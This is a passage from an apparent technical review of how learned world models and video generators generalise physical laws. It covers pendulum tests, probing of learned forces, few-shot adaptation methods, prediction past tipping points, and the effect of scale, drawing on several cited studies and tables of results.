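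| Effect | Size in training | Models that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest response at the natural rhythm | Main part of the motion | 6 of 6 |
| Rise along an arc | 5.8% | 5 of 6 |
| Longer period for wide swings | 0.74% | 5 of 6 after seeing 2 seconds of motion; 1 of 6 from a single image |

Copying does not seem to explain the longer period of wide swings. Li and colleagues replaced the two seconds of real swinging with an artificial swing that ended in the same position but had the same period at every width. The models still slowed down for wide swings, only slightly less than before. When they halved, switched or stopped the shaking midway, the most accurate model, Wan, followed the change in 60 of 63 cases, and the weakest followed it in 27.

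A model can have learned a law and still fail to apply it when it starts from a single image. When Hunyuan was given a still image of a lamp released at 60 degrees, the lamp hung in the air. When it was given two seconds of motion ending in the same position, the lamp swung with nearly the right physics. A second-order law needs both position and velocity, and a still image shows only position. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports a related weakness in models that plan from images. These models recovered velocity poorly, and supplying it improved their predictions, but they remained less accurate than models that received the true state.

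Here too, lower error did not mean better generalization. Li and colleagues trained two small models from scratch on the same videos. Their errors on lamps like those in training were about half Wan's, and both reproduced the longer period after seeing some motion. But when three lamps hung in the scene, both models merged them into one, because every training video had a single lamp. All six adapted generators kept the lamps separate, so their earlier training on other videos seems to have helped with new layouts. The researchers also extended Wan to a block that rocks and strikes the floor. Wan reproduced less than a third of the block's sudden loss of speed at impact.

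### Readable, used and correct

A linear probe can recover the force from a network's activations even if the network never uses it to make predictions. In Liu and colleagues' dataset, position alone determines the force, so a probe may be able to partly read it from a rich representation of position. A probe of their long-context model reached an $R^2$ of about 0.9 for force, even though, on their account, the model predicts by fitting ellipses. There would be stronger evidence that a network uses the force if changing the encoded force inside it made the predicted path bend as expected.

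A probe's failure to find a quantity doesn't prove that the model lacks it. The orbit model's linear map of space was off by about 11 AU, but the model predicted positions far more precisely, so it must handle location in some form that the probe misses. Probe results also depend on how the quantity is described. Vafa and colleagues cite work on Othello networks in which probing for the colour of each piece gave different results from probing for whose piece it was, although either can be worked out from the other if we know whose turn it is.

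The inductive bias probe avoids some of these problems because it tests behaviour, but a low score doesn't mean that the model has learned nothing it can reuse. Training the Othello transformer on game moves left one of the probe's two scores almost unchanged and lowered the other, yet it raised the network's accuracy at identifying which player has more pieces from 75 to 96 percent.

Scores for force direction can instead overstate what a model has learned. On one elongated orbit, Christou and colleagues found that replacing a model's force predictions with their average slightly improved the direction score, from 0.37 to 0.39. A planet spends most of its time at the far end of such an orbit, where the force hardly changes direction, so a model can score fairly well even if its predictions don't change as the planet moves.

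A structured model such as Neural Force Field necessarily uses the force its network outputs, because the integrator computes the motion from that force. The force may still be wrong in any such model, but researchers can check it directly by comparing the network's output with the true force, including at distances and speeds outside the training range.

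## Learning a new system from a few observations

Few-shot learning can mean training a whole model on a small number of recordings, as with Neural Force Field. The same term also covers a model that has trained on thousands of other recordings and then receives a few seconds of motion from a new system. Researchers use it for three designs, which measure different things:

| Design | Earlier training | Use of the few observations | What success shows |
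|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | None | To fit the whole model | The model's built-in assumptions suit the system |
| Adaptation | Many related systems | To adjust some or all of the weights | Earlier training left little to learn about the new system |
| In-context inference | Many related systems | As extra input to a model with frozen weights | The model can work out a system's properties from its motion |

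*MetaKoopman* (2026) includes a formal statement of adaptation. Let $\mathcal D^{tr}$ and $\mathcal D^{test}$ be two sets of recordings of the same system $\mathcal T$, $\theta$ the weights after earlier training, and $\mathcal A$ the procedure that adapts them. The goal is

$$\min_{\theta,\mathcal A}\ \mathbb E_{\mathcal T}\big[\mathcal L(\mathcal D^{test},\theta')\big],\qquad \theta'=\mathcal A(\mathcal D^{tr},\theta).$$

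The test recordings are new, but they come from the system the model has just adapted to, so adaptation is a weaker test of whether a model has learned a law than prediction without any data from that system. In the earlier gravity example, three candidate laws fitted the training data equally well, but only one was right when gravity halved. If each model is given data from one fall under the new gravity and rescales its acceleration to match, all three get the right value and predict further falls equally well. In-context inference is a weaker test for the same reason.

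Some properties, however, are impossible to predict without observations. *PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an opaque bottle that looks the same whether or not it contains water, so no model can tell from a picture how it will respond to a push.

### One trajectory and a known equation

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Neural Constitutive Laws From Motion Observations for Generalizable PDE Dynamics*, trained from scratch on a single trajectory. They could do so because they supplied most of the physics. Every material in their experiments obeys

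$$\rho_0\ddot\phi=\nabla\cdot P+\rho_0 b,$$

which is Newton's second law for a continuous material. Here $\phi$ gives the current position of each bit of material, $\rho_0$ is the density, $b$ stands for gravity and similar forces, and $P$ is the stress, which describes how neighbouring parts push and pull on each other. This equation holds for jelly and water alike. The two differ in their *constitutive law*, the rule that gives the stress for a given deformation. One small network learns this rule, and another learns how much of a deformation is permanent, as when plasticine keeps a dent. A conventional simulator does the rest.

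The training recording shows a cube of 1,000 particles moving inside a box for half a second. Ma and colleagues compared the simulated positions with the recorded ones and passed the error back through the simulator to the networks, so they needed no measurements of stress. They then changed the conditions in four ways: twice the duration, new starting velocities and spins, a more complicated shape with about 30,000 particles, and a sloping floor. For the sloping floor they showed only pictures. The mean squared errors, averaged over jelly, sand, plasticine and water, were:

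| Model | Training trajectory | First three changes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned material law | 0.000086 | 0.00019 |
| Same model before training | 0.068 | 0.077 |
| Graph network | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Correct formula, fitted constants | 0.000000076 | 0.000000051 |

The graph network's error rose almost sevenfold under the changed conditions. On new shapes, it did worse than the untrained hybrid model for three of the four materials, presumably because even a material with random properties falls and hits the floor correctly in a real simulator. This graph network already learns how much force acts on each particle, so the failure doesn't come from decoding positions instead of learning forces. It lacks the rule that connects force to stress and deformation. It also had far less data than usual, since earlier work trained such networks on at least 1,000 trajectories. The comparison therefore shows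 how much data the supplied equation can replace, but gives little evidence of how well a graph network could do with more data.

More specific assumptions helped when they were right. A rival model that allowed only elastic deformation beat the full model on jelly, which has no permanent deformation, but its error on sand in a new shape was 0.23, compared with 0.00036 for the full model. The full model also needed two constraints. When Ma and colleagues removed the rule that undeformed material has no stress, the plasticine simulation became unstable. When they removed the rule that rotating the material rotates its stress, training converged to a worse fit.

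The method also learned from one video of real dough hitting the ground, and its prediction for a star-shaped piece looked realistic. The method requires the object's initial shape and the tracked motion of points throughout the material (in two dimensions, across the whole visible surface). These tests change almost everything except the material. A new material would require a new recording and more training.

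### Two or three instances of a known principle

Peng and Zhu (2025), in *Variational Learning of Physical Intuition from a Few Observations*, report generalization from only two or three "observations", but their networks don't train on recorded motion. They learn to solve problems whose physics is already known. For a projectile of mass $m$ with flight time $T$, for example, the true path minimizes a quantity called the action,

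$$S=\int_0^T\Big(\tfrac12 m|v|^2-mgy\Big)\,dt.$$

The network takes a time and a target position and outputs a point on the path. Training alternates between targets, lowering the action for one at a time. Each "observation" is therefore a choice of target, and the training loss contains the complete physics.

In one test, the network predicts how a square plate, clamped at its edges, bends under pressure. After training on one combination of pressure and plate size, it was accurate at 14 points on a grid of combinations. Two training combinations raised this to 1,968 points, and three to 4,618. Some of the other tests are easier than they sound. With a fixed flight time, the exact height of the projectile is

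$$y(t)=\frac{t}{T}H+\tfrac12 g\,t\,(T-t),$$

where $H$ is the height of the target. The path depends on the target's position only linearly, so three targets that don't lie on one line are in principle enough to determine it for every other target.

The method needs a formula for the energy or action, and a large enough network. The network needed about 100 to 200 parameters for the simpler problems and 1,000 to 3,000 for a nitrogen molecule. The instances must also be connected; training on a tightly bonded nitrogen molecule and one with its atoms fully separated failed until Peng and Zhu added an intermediate distance. Each experiment varies the numbers within one problem, so none tests the method on extra objects or new kinds of collision.

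### Shared weights and two adjustable numbers

Adaptation methods are useful when nobody can supply the equation but recordings of several related systems exist. Kirchmeyer, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model*, split the weights of a network into a shared part and a part specific to each system $e$:

$$\theta^e=\theta^c+W\xi^e.$$

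All systems share the base weights $\theta^c$ and the matrix $W$, but each has its own $\xi^e$, a list of at most two numbers in these experiments. For balls falling under different gravity, one number could be enough. $W$ would then describe how every weight changes as gravity increases, and $\xi^e$ would set the size of that change. Training fits all three parts and penalizes large departures from the shared weights. For a new system, the researchers freeze $\theta^c$ and $W$ and fit only $\xi^e$ to a single trajectory. They then test the model on 32 other trajectories of that system.

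On a model of predators and prey, this method's squared error was $1.4\times10^{-5}$ on the training systems and $1.2\times10^{-5}$ on new ones. MAML, a well-known method that adapts all the weights with a few training steps, had an error of $60\times10^{-5}$ on the training systems and $3{,}150\times10^{-5}$ on new ones. With ten trajectories of the new system instead of one, MAML's error was still $173\times10^{-5}$. Every method in this comparison used the same network to output a rate of change and integrated it. Integration did not prevent MAML's failure, so the large difference comes from how each method adapts.

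The method worked best when $\xi^e$ had one entry for each physical parameter that varied between systems. The model could not represent all the differences with fewer entries, and extra entries made it slightly less accurate. Kirchmeyer and colleagues also adapted the predator-prey model to 2,601 systems on a grid of parameter values, using one trajectory from each. Errors were very low for parameter values between those of the nine training systems and stayed low just outside that range, but they increased farther out.

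### Past a tipping point without retraining

Trede and colleagues investigated why models with shared weights and a few system-specific numbers fail far from their training systems, and identified three shortcomings in earlier models. They also set a harder task, in which the model has to predict what happens beyond a *tipping point* without any data from the new conditions. A tipping point is a parameter value at which a system's long-run behaviour changes in kind, for example from rest to steady oscillation.

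A physical parameter usually appears in only one or two places in the equations, whereas the adjustable number in these models can change every weight. The unnecessary changes may be harmless within the training range, but outside it they grow in proportion to the adjustable number. Trede and colleagues address this by restricting the pattern of changes and adding a penalty that pushes most of them to zero.

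A model with a single adjustable number also cannot change where a system comes to rest independently of how fast it gets there. For example, the solution of $\dot x=c-kx$ approaches $c/k$ at rate $k$. Suppose a model has learned $c=1+2l$ and $k=1+l$, where $l$ is its adjustable number. Its resting point is 1 for $l=0$, 1.5 for $l=1$ and 1.9 for $l=9$, and stays below 2 however large $l$ becomes, but the real system's resting point might go past 2. The remedy, *feature splitting*, uses one number for the weights that only shift the motion, like $c$, and another for those that affect its rates, like $k$.

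The remaining problem affects only models that predict in fixed time steps. If $\dot x=-px$, a step of 0.1 multiplies $x$ by $e^{-0.1p}$, which is nonlinear in $p$ even though the law is linear in $p$. The correct factor is 0.905 for $p=1$ and 0.368 for $p=10$. A model that extends the straight line $1-0.1p$ gets 0.9 for $p=1$, which is close, but 0 for $p=10$, which is useless. Trede and colleagues give a formula for how far such a model can extrapolate before the error exceeds a chosen limit, but they offer no remedy. A neural ODE avoids the problem because it learns the rate $\dot x$ directly, which is a theoretical reason to expect continuous-time models to transfer better to new parameter values.

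Trede and colleagues tested the first remedy on the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere. They trained neural ODEs on 16 values of a control parameter between 5 and 22.5, where the system always settles at one of two resting points. The system becomes chaotic when the parameter reaches about 24 to 25. The standard model failed there, while the restricted one reproduced the chaotic motion well beyond the training range.

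One test of feature splitting used the Selkov model of how cells break down sugar. All the training data came from conditions in which the system comes to rest. As the control parameter fell below the training range, the models with feature splitting correctly predicted that steady oscillations would begin and then, as it fell further, stop. This worked in both continuous and discrete time, so the time-step problem did not determine the result here. Giving a standard model two adjustable numbers without assigning them separate roles did not help.

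These predictions use no recordings from beyond the tipping point, but the user must supply the new value of the control parameter. A simple curve fitted to the adjustable numbers from training then extrapolates them to that value. The theory also assumes that the parameter enters the equations linearly, or can do so after a change of variable. Göring and colleagues proved that, without restrictions on the model, data from one regime cannot determine the behaviour in another. These assumptions restrict the model enough to make the prediction possible.

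### Inferring physics from a short clip

In-context inference needs neither a known parameter value nor further training. In Luo and colleagues' method, a robot first interacts with the scene, for example by making random movements. An encoder compresses a 12-frame clip of this interaction and the robot's actions into a *physics descriptor* of 64 numbers, which the world model receives as an extra input at every step. During training, the clip and the motion to predict come from different recordings with the same physics, so the clip provides information about the physics without showing the motion to be predicted.

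The researchers trained the model on 135 physical configurations for each of four simulated tasks and tested it on 15 others. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block with an unknown centre of mass, moving an arm with unknown joint damping, bouncing a ball into a cup off a table with unknown damping, and sliding a puck with unknown mass, friction and air drag. A planner then used the model to choose actions. It succeeded in the following percentages of 75 trials per task:

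| Extra input to the world model | Block | Arm | Ball | Puck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 26.7 |
| Physics descriptor | 62.7 | 61.3 | 80.0 | 56.0 |
| Parameters estimated from the clip | 57.3 | 69.3 | 77.3 | 69.3 |
| True parameters | 60.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 |

The gains for the ball and the puck are large. With 75 trials, each percentage has a standard error of up to about 6 points, so the smaller gains for the block and the arm could be due to chance. Estimating named parameters worked better than the descriptor on two tasks, but it requires someone to know which parameters matter and to label them in the training data.

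The 15 test configurations came from the same ranges as the training ones, so they mostly test interpolation. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues moved the damping of one arm joint outside its training range. The model that received the true damping value became much less accurate, while the one with the descriptor remained fairly accurate. Data from the target system makes such a test much easier, because a clip records how the arm actually moves, while a model given only the damping value has to extrapolate its effect.

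The clip has to contain the relevant evidence. If the ball never touches the table, the model can't learn from the clip how it bounces. The method also assumes that the physics stays constant, and someone has to know which training recordings share the same physics. The method in *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) may avoid this last requirement by inferring which recordings belong together. On predator-prey systems, it did about as well as a model that was given the groupings. *MetaPusher* (2026) has no separate exploration phase. It starts pushing an unfamiliar object straight away and updates its model as it goes.

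In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a frozen model can handle new combinations of rules. They trained models on individual hidden rules that change what an action does in a grid world, then tested them on pairs of rules. The model predicted the next state correctly 31.6 percent of the time without examples from the new world and 69.3 percent of the time with 256 observed transitions. In a related experiment, transitions from a different layout with the same rules helped just as much as those from the same layout, while transitions from the right layout with the wrong rules lowered accuracy from 31.8 to 22.0 percent. The model was therefore using the consequences of actions rather than recognizing the layout.

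The model had more trouble with an entirely new rule, often predicting movement straight through a new kind of gate that should have blocked sideways movement. More pretraining did not reliably help with new combinations. From the smallest to the largest training budget, the accuracy gained from the 256 transitions grew by 34.5 percentage points. But at the largest budgets, the error in the model's internal predictions for new pairs began to rise again while the training error kept falling. The benefit for navigation also shrank, from a peak of 45.9 percentage points to 26.6.

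### Whether varied data can replace structure

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, distinguish two ways in which a model can use observations from a new system. In *environment recognition*, it picks the closest match among the systems it trained on. More observations improve the choice, but the mismatch between the chosen system and the new one accounts for at least part of the remaining error. In *environment learning*, the model works out the new dynamics from the observations themselves, and the bound on its error after $T$ observations shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. Training on many varied systems favours learning over recognition. The researchers suggest that very long training can shift models back towards recognition, which would fit the late rise in error that Yan and colleagues found.

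The guarantee for environment learning is far from few-shot. It applies only when

$$T>4|S|^2|A|^2\log\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. For a tiny world with 10 states, 4 actions and $\delta=0.05$, this means more than 50,000 observations. A model that succeeds after 12 frames must bring most of its knowledge from earlier training or from its architecture.

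The range of the training systems matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes experiments with 480 models, each trained on 4 to 2,048 simple tasks. When the tasks were numerous but too similar, the models did well on new tasks within the training range and badly outside it. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that models trained on sufficiently diverse tasks can generalize to regions the training distribution doesn't cover. The proof relies on the tasks sharing a simple structure, in the form of low-dimensional subspaces.

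Varied data can therefore replace some built-in physics, as it did for the three-body model trained on both attraction and repulsion. Neither Yan and colleagues' model nor Luo and colleagues' has a built-in force, energy or equation of motion. But the data must cover the kinds of change the model will have to handle, which takes many recordings. Luo and colleagues' datasets contain between 3,000 and 36,000 recordings per task, whereas Ma and colleagues needed only one because they already had the equation.

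The adaptation methods also build in structure, even though they use general-purpose networks. They all assume that related systems follow laws of the same form and differ in a few properties that stay constant during prediction. Luo and colleagues build in little beyond that. Kirchmeyer and colleagues' model also predicts a rate of change and integrates it, adapts to each system by adjusting only two numbers, and is trained to stay close to the shared weights. To predict beyond a tipping point without new data, Trede and colleagues had to add further assumptions about where a parameter enters the equations and which parts of the motion it affects.

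## Large video and physics models: whether scale closes the gap

Varied training data can replace some built-in physics, so one response to poor transfer is to train much larger models on much more data. Video is an obvious source because recordings are plentiful and a network can learn to predict the next frames without anyone listing the objects in a scene or measuring their masses. Oh describes video as a rich and scalable source of supervision because it shows how motion and interactions unfold over time. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents video generation as a direct route to a world model.

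To judge whether scale improves transfer, researchers need to know which test scenes are new to the model. They can be sure of this only if they control the training data.

### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

Kang and colleagues trained video models from scratch entirely on simulated videos. In the simplest videos, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. In others, two balls collide head-on without losing energy, or a ball thrown sideways falls under gravity. Each model receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out each ball's velocity, and generates the remaining 29.

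It is a *diffusion* model. During training, the researchers add random noise to a compressed version of each video, and the network learns to remove it. To predict, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many steps, guided by the known frames. It generates all the frames together and has no built-in position, velocity or force, so it has even less physical structure than SlotFormer.

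The training balls had radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4, in the simulator's units. The out-of-distribution tests used balls whose radius, speed, or both fell outside these ranges, with speeds up to 6. Kang and colleagues increased the training set from 30,000 to 3 million videos and the network from 22 million to 310 million parameters, then measured the average error in the balls' velocity.

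For a ball at constant speed, scaling up reduced the error inside the training ranges from 0.022 to 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method gives even on the true videos. Outside the training ranges, the 310-million-parameter model with the most data had an error of 0.427, about 36 times as high. A 90-million-parameter model had an out-of-range error of 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A 456-million-parameter model did no better. Collisions and falls followed the same pattern.

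Compressing and restoring the true videos barely changed the measured velocities, so video compression does not explain the failure. Pretraining on internet video did not help. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, an older released generator, on the constant-speed task, and its out-of-range error was 0.908, compared with 0.358 for their own 90-million-parameter model. Stable Video Diffusion was also less accurate inside the training range, so it may have adapted poorly to such plain videos.

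The law that the model failed to extend is very simple. If $x_t$ is the ball's position in frame $t$, then

$$x_{t+1}=2x_t-x_{t-1}.$$

This formula is linear in the coordinates and holds at any speed. A model with second-order structure only has to learn that the acceleration is zero. The video model does not have this advantage, because the relation between one image and the next is not linear in the pixels. The test therefore strongly favours models with built-in structure, although Kang and colleagues did not run one.

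However, supplying the state as an extra input is not enough. When the researchers also gave the network the initial state as numbers in the collision task, its out-of-range error rose slightly. Describing the state in words raised the error much more. The researchers suspect the network overfitted to patterns in the extra input.

### Filling gaps and copying examples

The same models did much better when the new values lay between familiar ones. But when Kang and colleagues left a wide gap in the training data, using only speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, the model tended to speed up or slow down balls with intermediate speeds until they resembled a training example. With a narrower gap, the model kept most balls at the right speed. Adding a few speeds from the middle of the gap also helped, even with the same total number of videos.

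Each collision depends on two starting velocities, so we can plot it as a point in a plane. When the researchers removed square patches from the middle of the training region, the model still predicted collisions inside those patches well. Its errors were large only for points outside the *convex hull* of the training data, the region inside a rubber band stretched around all the training points.

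Further tests suggest that the model handles unfamiliar cases by imitating the nearest training example. Kang and colleagues trained one model on videos of fast balls that all moved to the right, and another on the same videos plus their mirror images. Given a slow ball moving to the right, the first model made it move too fast. The second sometimes made it reverse direction mid-screen, apparently because a mirrored video was the closest match.

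To find out what "closest" means, the researchers tested the model on combinations of properties that conflicted with its training examples. In one experiment, every training ball was red and every training square was blue. When a test video began with a red square, the model turned it into a ball immediately after the given frames. It also turned blue balls into squares. This happened in all 1,400 test cases, so the model matched examples by colour rather than shape. Similar tests with other pairs of properties showed that colour had the most influence on the match, followed by size, velocity and then shape.

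The order may reflect how many pixels each property affects. Changing an object's colour alters almost all of its pixels, while turning a ball into a square alters mainly the corners. The order is poorly suited to physics, because a ball's colour has no effect on its motion. When Kang and colleagues trained a model on fast blue balls and slow red ones, slow blue balls sped up in the test. With only one colour in the training data, the speeds stayed correct. The model could still usually combine a familiar size with a familiar speed in a new way, except near the extremes, so it was not only imitating training examples.

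### More varied combinations

Scale helped most with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues used the PHYRE simulator to make scenes with a red ball and four objects of different types, chosen from eight types such as jars, bars and standing sticks. Each of the 70 possible combinations of four types formed a template. The researchers kept ten templates for testing and trained on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos per template. Ten people then judged whether the generated videos looked physically possible.

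| Training templates | Network parameters | Implausible videos, familiar templates | Implausible videos, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 90 million | 3% | 24% |

Both more templates and a larger network reduced the share of implausible videos. The number of videos grew with the number of templates, so the table cannot fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Kang and colleagues credit variety. The results on familiar templates support this explanation, since they hardly changed with ten times as many videos.

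The six-template result shows that the video model had not learned how each pair of object types interacts. The researchers chose those templates so that every pair appeared together at least once. A model that had learned the pairwise interactions, as an interaction network is designed to do, should in principle have handled most new templates, but the video model needed training on many more combinations of object types.

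The 60-template test is also easier than it may seem, because every test template shares three of its four objects with at least seven training templates. Replacing one object in a template gives 16 other templates, and at most nine of those can be in the test set. The raters also judged by first impression, and could easily have missed a ball that fell at slightly the wrong speed.

### Cubes, cloth and robot arms

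*ACWM-Phys* partly revises this account. It trains a separate diffusion model for each of eight simulated robot tasks. Each model predicts the rest of a video from one image and the robot's planned actions. The errors below are mean squared errors, in thousandths, over the moving parts of the image.

| Task | Change in the test | Familiar | New | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing cubes | Positions, number of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
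| Pouring water | Amount of water | 11.8 | 14.2 | 1.2 |
| Stacking cubes | Direction of placement | 10.9 | 13.4 | 1.2 |
| Moving cloth | Size of the cloth | 63.7 | 93.7 | 1.5 |
| Two-link arm | Goal positions | 5.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| Pushing sand | Arrangement of the sand | 6.2 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
| Seven-joint arm | Larger workspace | 13.5 | 53.8 | 4.0 |
| Pushing rope | Longer rope | 2.6 | 12.9 | 4.9 |

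*ACWM-Phys* attributes the differences mainly to task complexity, since the seven-joint arm and the cloth have the largest absolute increases in error. The rope fits this explanation less well. Its error rises almost fivefold, although two numbers are enough to control the pusher and the test rope is only 11 percent longer than the longest training rope.

Larger models did transfer better here. Going from about 200 million to 800 million parameters cut the error in new scenes, measured over the whole image, by 32 percent for the seven-joint arm and 16 percent for the cloth. Errors in familiar scenes fell less, by 19 and 7 percent. The larger model's error on the arm was still 3.8 times as high in new scenes as in familiar ones, down from 4.5 times for the small model.

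More data helped too. With four times as many recordings of cube pushing, the error in new scenes fell by half and almost matched the error in familiar scenes. For pouring water, the error in new scenes also fell, but by less than the error in familiar ones.

These gains do not directly contradict the results for bouncing balls. In the data experiment, the robot models trained on only 250 to about 2,000 recordings, so they had much more room to improve than a model trained on 3 million videos. The measures also differ. Pixel error can fall because images get sharper, whereas Kang and colleagues measured velocity.

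Changing the small model's design helped nearly as much as quadrupling its size. When the network attended to the robot's commands through separate connections, its error for the seven-joint arm in new scenes fell from 6.6 to 4.6 thousandths. Some of the remaining errors could not occur in a model with a fixed list of objects. In new scenes, cubes sometimes vanished, and part of the water disappeared as the robot poured it.

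### Waves, flows and reactions

*Physics foundation models* are large models trained on simulations of many kinds of physical system instead of on video. They predict how a whole field changes, such as the speed of a fluid at every point. They do not track objects, so they provide only indirect evidence about models that predict how balls and blocks move.

*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* compared five architectures on eight kinds of dynamics and 25 test conditions. Each architecture had one version trained from scratch and three pretrained versions of increasing size. The benchmark makes the dynamics "stronger" by skipping frames, which changes the time between frames but not the physical law. Frame spacings outside the training range still raised the error on waves to about nine times its level within that range. A model that integrates a rate of change could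 in principle adjust by changing its time step.

The researchers also varied the training data while keeping the total amount fixed. Replacing a mostly simple mix with a mostly complex one had two apparently conflicting effects:

| | Mostly simple mix | Mostly complex mix |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error, familiar conditions | 0.240 | 0.224 |
| Relative error, new frame spacings | 0.436 | 0.424 |
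| Average ratio of new to familiar error | 4.33 | 4.98 |

Predictions improved in both conditions, but the ratio grew because the familiar error fell by a larger proportion. The average ratio is so high because systems with tiny familiar errors count heavily toward it. The benchmark paper emphasizes the growing ratio, but someone who needs accurate predictions would still choose the complex mix.

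Larger models often predicted better, but not reliably. The largest of the three pretrained sizes was the best in 23 of the 40 combinations of architecture and dynamics. In a quarter of the comparisons, a larger version did worse than the smallest. At the same model size, pretraining made predictions worse in 15 of the 40 combinations. For one architecture, pretraining cut the error on a decaying system by 38 percent but tripled the error on a model of spreading populations.

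### More recordings of the same behaviour

Adding data may not help if the new recordings show the same behavior as the old ones. Nam and colleagues trained models on experts performing four tasks, then tested them on eight variants with different goals. Statistical checks confirmed that the individual positions and actions in the tests were familiar, but their combinations were rare in the training data.

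Suppose that an expert in state $s$ chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, and that $T$ describes the true dynamics. The recordings then follow

$$T^{\pi}(s'\mid s)=\int T(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,da,$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If the expert nearly always does the same thing in a given state, a model can predict $s'$ from $s$ alone and ignore the action, as in the block-pushing task. Recording the same expert for twice as long leaves this shortcut just as accurate.

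Nam and colleagues looked for the shortcut by changing the action in a model's input and measuring how much the prediction changed. Predictions changed less where the experts had behaved most predictably, such as when approaching the block they were about to push. A small change is consistent with the models' failures on new goals, though it does not prove that a prediction is wrong.

Better vision would not solve the whole problem, since models given the true state also did worse on variants with contact. Nam and colleagues did not vary model size or the amount of data, so their results are evidence about what kind of data scaling needs, but they do not test the effect of scale. Recordings of more varied behaviour should help, but it is hard to know when they cover enough combinations.

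### Testing released video models

The largest video models come from companies that rarely disclose their training data in full, so outside researchers can test only what the finished models do. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 40 simple experiments to continue, each from a still image and a text description of what should happen. Software checked whether each video obeyed a physical relation.

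The researchers chose relations that need no ruler or clock. A ball thrown at 45 degrees that lands at its starting height should rise to a quarter of the distance it travels, whatever its speed and however strong gravity is. For two pendulums with lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$ and periods $T_1$ and $T_2$, the error and the score are

$$e=\left|\frac{(T_1/T_2)^2}{L_1/L_2}-1\right|,\qquad \text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e/0.2}.$$

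If one pendulum is four times as long as the other, its period should be twice as long. A video in which the period is only 1.5 times as long has an error of 0.44 and scores 0.31. Each video's final score, out of 100, combines such physical scores with up to 15 points for visual consistency, but videos with poor consistency get no credit for their physics.

Seedance 2.5 did best, with an average of 57.8, and CogVideoX 1.5 did worst, with 18.8. The results varied widely between tasks:

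| Task | Best model | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| Pendulums with different masses | 80.4 | 53.1 |
| Ball rolling without slipping | 75.6 | 36.0 |
| Free fall | 34.5 | 26.6 |
| Thrown ball | 39.0 | 17.7 |
| Collision of equal masses | 26.1 | 15.2 |

The models did best on the vessels, where the correct result is a familiar, steady picture. They did much worse on tasks that depend on the timing or exact path of a motion. Free-fall videos had an average physical score of only about 14 to 17 out of 100, and most of that came from the consistency check, which is worth 12 to 15 points and which all of them passed.

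The measuring software gave animations that obeyed the laws an average score of 97.5, so a high score is achievable. It is less reliable for comparing individual generated videos. Its rankings of pairs of videos matched a human rater's in 52 percent of cases, compared with 57 percent between two human raters.

### Accidents and rare rules

Released models also tend to continue a scene in the most ordinary way. In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) collected 1,487 clips of real accidents, such as falls and kitchen mishaps, and cut each one at the moment the accident became unavoidable. They had four video models continue 510 of the clips. In a second condition, the video models also received a warning about what was about to go wrong, written by a language model that had seen only the frames before the cut. People judged whether each generated video showed the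 same event as the real one.

| Model | Same event, no warning | Same event, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wan-2.7 | 14.0% | 62.2% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 10.0% | 16.2% |
| PixVerse | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| Wan-VACE | 6.8% | 19.4% |

Wan-2.7 can evidently show many of these accidents but seldom does so unprompted. The 95 percent interval around its 62.2 percent is wide, from 46 to 78. The warning also describes the likely consequence, so the language model may have made the prediction, with the video model only illustrating it. Cosmos3-Super was also at a disadvantage because it used only the last fifth of a second before the cut, which may be too short to show that someone is losing their balance.

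A preference for common outcomes can come from the training data. Xiao, Bao and colleagues studied this in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (2026), using simulated collisions between objects that always look the same but differ in bounciness and relative mass. The model watches a demonstration, then predicts five seconds of a new scene in which the same collision rule holds. In the most unbalanced training set, common rules appear 16 times as often as rare ones. In an example with a rare rule, a competing method predicted the path that the common rule would have produced, despite the demonstration.

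Their own method, RIFT, has some built-in structure. It predicts the next position as

$$\hat x_{t+1}=x_t+(x_t-x_{t-1})+b_t+A_t z,$$

so objects keep a constant velocity unless the learned terms $b_t$ and $A_t$, which depend on the current scene, change it. The vector $z$ describes the current rule, and RIFT estimates it from the demonstration. It compares candidate rules by how well they explain what happened, minus an adjustable bonus of $\tau\log n$ for a rule that occurred $n$ times in training. With $\tau=1$, a rule that was 16 times as common gets an advantage of about 2.8 over a rare one. Setting $\tau$ to zero removes the advantage without any retraining.

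In two-dimensional scenes, RIFT's average position error was 0.090 metres, compared with 0.177 for the best competing method trained on the same scenes. Two released video models, Cosmos-Predict2.5 and Wan2.2, had errors of 0.438 and 0.469, but they had no training on these scenes, so the specialized methods that did are a fairer comparison. Three of those methods used the same pretrained network for object interactions as RIFT and had errors of 0.220 to 0.299, so RIFT's advantage over them must come from how it infers and applies the rule.

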